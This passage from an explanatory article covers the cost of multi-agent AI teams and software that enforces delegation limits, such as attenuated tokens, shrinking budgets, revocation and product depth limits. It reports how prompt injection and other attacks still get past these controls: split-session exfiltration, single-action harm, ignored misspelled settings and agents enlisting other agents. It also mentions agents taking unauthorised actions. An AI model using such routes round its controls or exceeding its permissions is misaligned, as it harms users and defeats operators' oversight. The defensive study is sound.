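Teams also cost more to run than single agents. The price depends largely on the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process. For each successful task, centralised teams in the study used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, and teams that combined an orchestrator with debate used about five times as many. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten, though most of their teams had no more than four members.

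Anthropic has reported better results from its research product. It found that multi-agent systems do well when many parts of a job can run in parallel or when there is too much information for one agent's working memory. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Users may not mind if the answer is worth the price, but a user who agreed to "some help with research" may not have expected to pay for so many tokens.

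Checking can offset part of the growth in errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents make independent errors and one surviving error spoils the result, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. A central agent that catches some errors lowers this limit. In the tree of 156, a checker that stopped three in four unauthorised acts would reduce the chance that at least one gets through from 14.5% to about 3.8%. If a check at each handoff restored four in five lost instructions, the chance that an instruction survives five handoffs would rise from 77% to 95%.

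Kim and colleagues measured a smaller benefit. Teams whose members checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while agents working separately made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were particularly good at remembering earlier information. But teams that made fewer factual errors didn't reliably finish more tasks, partly because coordination used effort that a single agent could spend on the work. Adding agents rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks. This study and the one by Stojanovska and colleagues both used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models will pass the 45% threshold on more tasks.

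Planning the meeting involves both kinds of work. Five subagents can each research one venue without knowing what the others find, much like the financial analysts. The bookings are more like the Minecraft wall, since the hotel depends on the venue and the catering order depends on who has accepted. Splitting those steps among five agents would add handoffs where an agent could leave out the rule about the two guests, and the agents would mostly wait for one another.

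## How can software enforce limits on re-delegation?

An instruction can get lost in a chain of agents, so important limits are safer in software that the agents can't change. This software is usually a gateway between the agents and their tools, which allows or blocks each attempt to read a file, send an email or make a payment. Surapani and colleagues consider a model's training a useful first filter but not enforcement, because a trained model complies only most of the time. A gateway with a spending limit blocks every payment above it, regardless of what is in the model's context.

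### Attenuation, step by step

With attenuation, an agent that hands off a subtask passes on only the permissions the subtask needs, and never more than it holds itself. If the meeting agent wants a subagent to book 20 hotel rooms, for example, it gives the subagent only the permissions needed to book them.

1. The user gives the meeting agent a token, which is a signed digital permission. It lets the agent spend up to $20,000 on the meeting, read the guest list and use the mailbox.
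2. The meeting agent derives a narrower token for the subagent by adding restrictions. The subagent may book only hotel rooms, spend at most $6,000, and see only names and arrival dates. The token expires at noon on Friday.
3. The subagent presents its token to the booking service, which checks the whole chain back to the user, including every added restriction. The service refuses a booking for $6,500, although the meeting agent could have spent that much itself.

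Existing token formats support much of this. A "macaroon" can carry restrictions on who may use it, and on how, where and when. The holder of a "Biscuit" token can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones.

A service can enforce only the restrictions its software can check. The hotel's system can compare a price with $6,000, but it probably has no field for a requirement that two guests stay in different buildings. Surapani and colleagues consider this problem unsolved between different agent systems, which don't share a vocabulary for describing permissions. If one agent may book "sensible accommodation" and authorizes the next to book "somewhere near the venue", no simple check can establish whether the second permission is narrower.

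### Scopes and budgets that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formal version of attenuation. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not take in one session (*X*). A new subagent's scope is the overlap of its parent's scope (1) and the scope of its own role (2):

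(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The symbol ∩ means only what appears in both sets, and ∪ means everything that appears in either. Permissions therefore shrink along the chain, and prohibitions accumulate. The surrounding software calculates the overlap, so an agent can't mistakenly give its helper a wider scope than its own.

For the hotel booking, the calculation might look like this:

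| | Meeting agent | Role of hotel booker | Booking subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Guest list, mailbox, card | Guest list, card, loyalty account | Guest list, card |
| Actions | Read, email outsiders, pay | Read, pay, cancel bookings | Read, pay |
| Data | Public, personal, health | Public, personal | Public, personal |
| Forbidden combinations | Reading dietary notes and emailing outsiders | Paying and changing card details | Both |

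The subagent can't use the mailbox because its role doesn't need it. It can't use the loyalty account either, because the meeting agent never had access to it.

Muruaga adds a budget with six ceilings, none of which can rise at a handoff. The figures below are invented, but the second row uses Muruaga's default of multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 at each handoff. The last column is for a helper that only compares room rates.

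| Ceiling | Meeting agent | Booking subagent | Its helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (handoffs still allowed) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blast radius (possible damage) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Irreversible actions | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Most sensitive data | Health | Personal | Public |
| Domains it may combine, such as email and payments | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Computing cost | $20 | $5 | $1 |

The sixth ceiling limits what the operator spends on running the agents, not what the agents spend on hotels. Muruaga leaves it to other software to check the details of a single action, such as the price of a booking. The token or the payment system would therefore have to impose the $6,000 limit on rooms.

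Muruaga measures blast radius by giving each resource a score between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40% of the score, irreversibility for another 40%, and data sensitivity for 20%. A non-refundable booking for 20 guests might score 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5 on these measures, which gives (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 1.0) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.66. The booking subagent, whose ceiling is 0.70, could make this booking, but its helper could not.

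Whatever a parent agent has already used also counts against its subagent's budget. Muruaga's sample score for a calendar entry is 0.14. If the meeting agent changes one entry before the handoff, the subagent has only 0.56 left and can no longer book the rooms. The sample score for emailing an outsider is 0.78, so 40 separate invitations would use 31.2 if each counted in full. An operator would have to choose the scores and ceilings carefully, or the budget would either block the meeting or hardly restrict anything.

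Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one handoff to the next, provided that the scores are consistent and used budget carries over. But the proof covers only a single chain of handoffs. If the meeting agent starts five booking subagents with a budget of 0.70 each, their budgets total 3.5, unless the software makes them draw on a shared budget.

Muruaga tested the system on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and the system gave the expected answer in every one. Muruaga designed both the rules and the scenarios, so the results are better evidence that the code follows the rules than that the rules are adequate.

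The other tests mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. On one public set of attacks, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. An attacker could also get around the list by reading data in one session and sending it in another.

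In a separate test, these protections reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval. For the meeting, for example, a rule against both reading dietary notes and emailing outsiders in the same session would stop a leak, but it would also stop the agent from telling the caterer how many guests can't eat nuts. Muruaga lets whoever starts the session declare such an exception in advance, but they have to anticipate the need for it.

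### Permission to grant permissions

By default, attenuation lets an agent pass on any permission it holds, but no more than it holds. This differs from agency law, where authority to do something yourself doesn't normally include authority to have somebody else do it.

A meta-permission, or permission to grant permissions, can restore the legal default by specifying which permissions an agent may pass on and to whom. For example, the meeting agent might be allowed to ask any outside agent for room rates but need the user's approval before letting one charge the card. It might be allowed to share the dietary notes only with its own copies. The software can then check whether the user has agreed to this kind of handoff, as well as whether the permissions have shrunk.

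*Overlaying Governance* describes two simple limits. A delegation can carry a number *K* that sets how many further handoffs it allows, so *K* = 0 forbids the agent from delegating at all. A delegation can also require approval from several principals to be valid, so an employer could require both the organiser and its data-protection officer to agree before health data leaves the company. The paper explains how its system could support both limits but leaves them out of the core model.

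Few users will write such rules for one meeting, so the operator's defaults will matter most. A default that lets an agent delegate to copies of itself within a spending limit, but not to outside agents, would roughly match the legal distinction between insiders and outsiders.

### Checking a helper's work

When the user's agent can't observe a helper directly, it may have to rely on attestation, which is a signed statement about the helper's work. Suppose the hotel group's agent gets some of the rooms from a supplier. It checks the supplier's booking, signs a report that the rooms are confirmed for $5,800, and sends the meeting agent both the report and the supplier's signed confirmation. The meeting agent then has to judge, perhaps with an independent auditor's help, how well the hotel group checks its suppliers.

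A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the rooms exist. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about permissions: a signed token can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that the human intended the action that followed.

Only 28% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Muruaga's system records each action before allowing it, and blocks any it can't record. It links each entry to the previous one, so later changes to an entry can be detected. Somebody could still delete the most recent entries unnoticed unless the operator keeps a copy of the latest link elsewhere.

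### Withdrawing a permission from every descendant

If the user cancels the hotel booking, the meeting agent, its booking subagent and any helpers below them should all lose the power to book. Revoking that power is difficult with tokens that a service can check without contacting the issuer. If the user cancels at 2 p.m. and the subagent's token lasts until 6 p.m., the subagent may still be able to book for four hours. A token that lasts ten minutes reduces the risk, but the agent has to keep renewing it. Surapani and colleagues say that canceling downstream subagents' permissions, along with their stored data and pending requests, is an unresolved problem.

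*Overlaying Governance* checks every request against a live record of who has delegated to whom, rather than relying on old tokens. An agent may use a resource only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a human who may use that resource. The agent must also have an active session in the right part of the organisation. If the user withdraws the meeting agent's delegation, every subagent that depends on it fails its next check, without anyone having to find those subagents first. A subagent keeps its access if a second valid chain supports it, for example because the user's assistant had also authorised the meeting agent.

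The paper proves that its rules work this way and measures how much they slow down access checks. In the largest test, with nearly 800,000 recorded relations, the median check took about 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agent rules. The average time more than doubled because some checks were much slower, but a user would still hardly notice the delay. The data was synthetic, the delegation chains extended at most two handoffs beyond the first agent, and the paper reports no attacks on the system.

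A live record works well if everyone uses the same one, and *Overlaying Governance* assumes a central system that all the agents can reach. That is realistic for subagents on one company's servers, but a hotel group would probably not let another company's system control which bookings its agent may make.

In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way for outsiders to verify an agent. It would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. The user would register the agent and issue it a delegation token. A hotel could then verify that it was dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acted for, and what that person had allowed. The token would also help a courier hired by the agent find out whom to ask for payment.

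South and colleagues present a design and a roadmap but no test results. *Overlaying Governance* objects that tokens like these have fixed contents and that a chain of agents would need several nested ones. The two approaches are still compatible because the live record can take in facts from tokens. An operator could use the record for its own subagents and give short-lived tokens to outside agents.

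Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed such systems without running experiments, suggest matching the method to the risk. An agent could use a token with narrow permissions for harmless reading, while the service itself would check riskier requests. A person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

### Limits in current products

Products mostly enforce simpler limits on the depth of a delegation chain and the number of agents. The table shows three products' default settings, as documented in 2026.

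| Product | Depth below the main agent | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents running at once |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 | 6 threads open at once |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active subagents for each agent |

In April 2026, OpenAI listed a default maximum depth of 1 for Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the main session counts as depth 0, so under that default, subagents can't start subagents of their own. Anthropic's Claude Code removes the tool for starting subagents when an ordinary subagent reaches the maximum depth. A fork at that depth still has the tool listed, but calling it returns an error. OpenClaw also gives agents at the maximum depth no tools for starting others.

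OpenClaw limits the number of subagents for each agent separately, so the total can still grow large. Five subagents each, down to five levels, would allow 3,906 agents at once, although OpenClaw also has a global limit that could stop the growth earlier. A shared budget avoids this problem. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that gives all subagents a common allowance, such as 100,000 tokens of text, and stops the work when they have used it up. For the meeting, the work might stop after the agent has booked the hotel but before it has secured the venue, so an operator should reserve enough tokens to finish or cancel what the agents have started.

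Somebody usually has to set narrower permissions. In Claude Code, a fork receives the same tools as its parent. A user can restrict other subagents in a settings file, but Claude Code ignores any setting name it doesn't recognise, without reporting an error. If a user types `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools`, the subagent keeps the tools the user meant to remove. Codex is safer here because it rejects unknown names in an agent's settings.

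A setting can also permit delegation without making this obvious. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may delegate suitable work to subagents on its own initiative at its "Ultra" level, while at other levels the user has to ask for subagents. Someone who chooses Ultra for the most careful reasoning may not realise that they have also allowed ChatGPT to delegate.

### What enforcement cannot do

Software can block actions outside an agent's scope, but it can't determine whether the principal would have wanted a particular helper. If an agent delegated a welcome note to a cheaper model with the right permissions, every check would pass, even if the principal wanted a stronger model to write it. A rule could require the stronger model, but someone would have to know that the principal cared which model was used.

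Muruaga tries to narrow this gap by comparing each action with a statement of the task that the user or operator writes in advance. This reduced the success rate of attacks that manipulated data from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded created false calendar entries during tasks that also involved writing data, so the system couldn't distinguish them from legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography won't solve the problem of intent. They suggest involving a person in important decisions or finding a formal way to prove that an action falls within the original instruction.

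Limiting access to a file also doesn't stop an agent that can read it from sharing its contents. A subagent without access to the guest list can still receive all 40 names if the meeting agent includes them in its request. Some research systems track private information as it moves between agents, but Surapani and colleagues found none that limits an agent's total use of information to what the original task needs.

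Agents can also enlist other agents that are already running, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An enlisted agent can use its own permissions for another agent's task, so it could pass every check on its scope. The operator would have to block or monitor the messages between the agents.

Software has even less control over a person. Suppose the agent hires a freelancer to bargain with the venue for up to $4,000. The operator can withhold the guest list from her, hold her fee until she has done the work, and ensure that nobody signs the venue contract without the user's approval. But no permission token can stop her from telling the venue by phone that her client would pay $4,000. To prevent that, the operator has to rely on her contract and on having chosen someone trustworthy.
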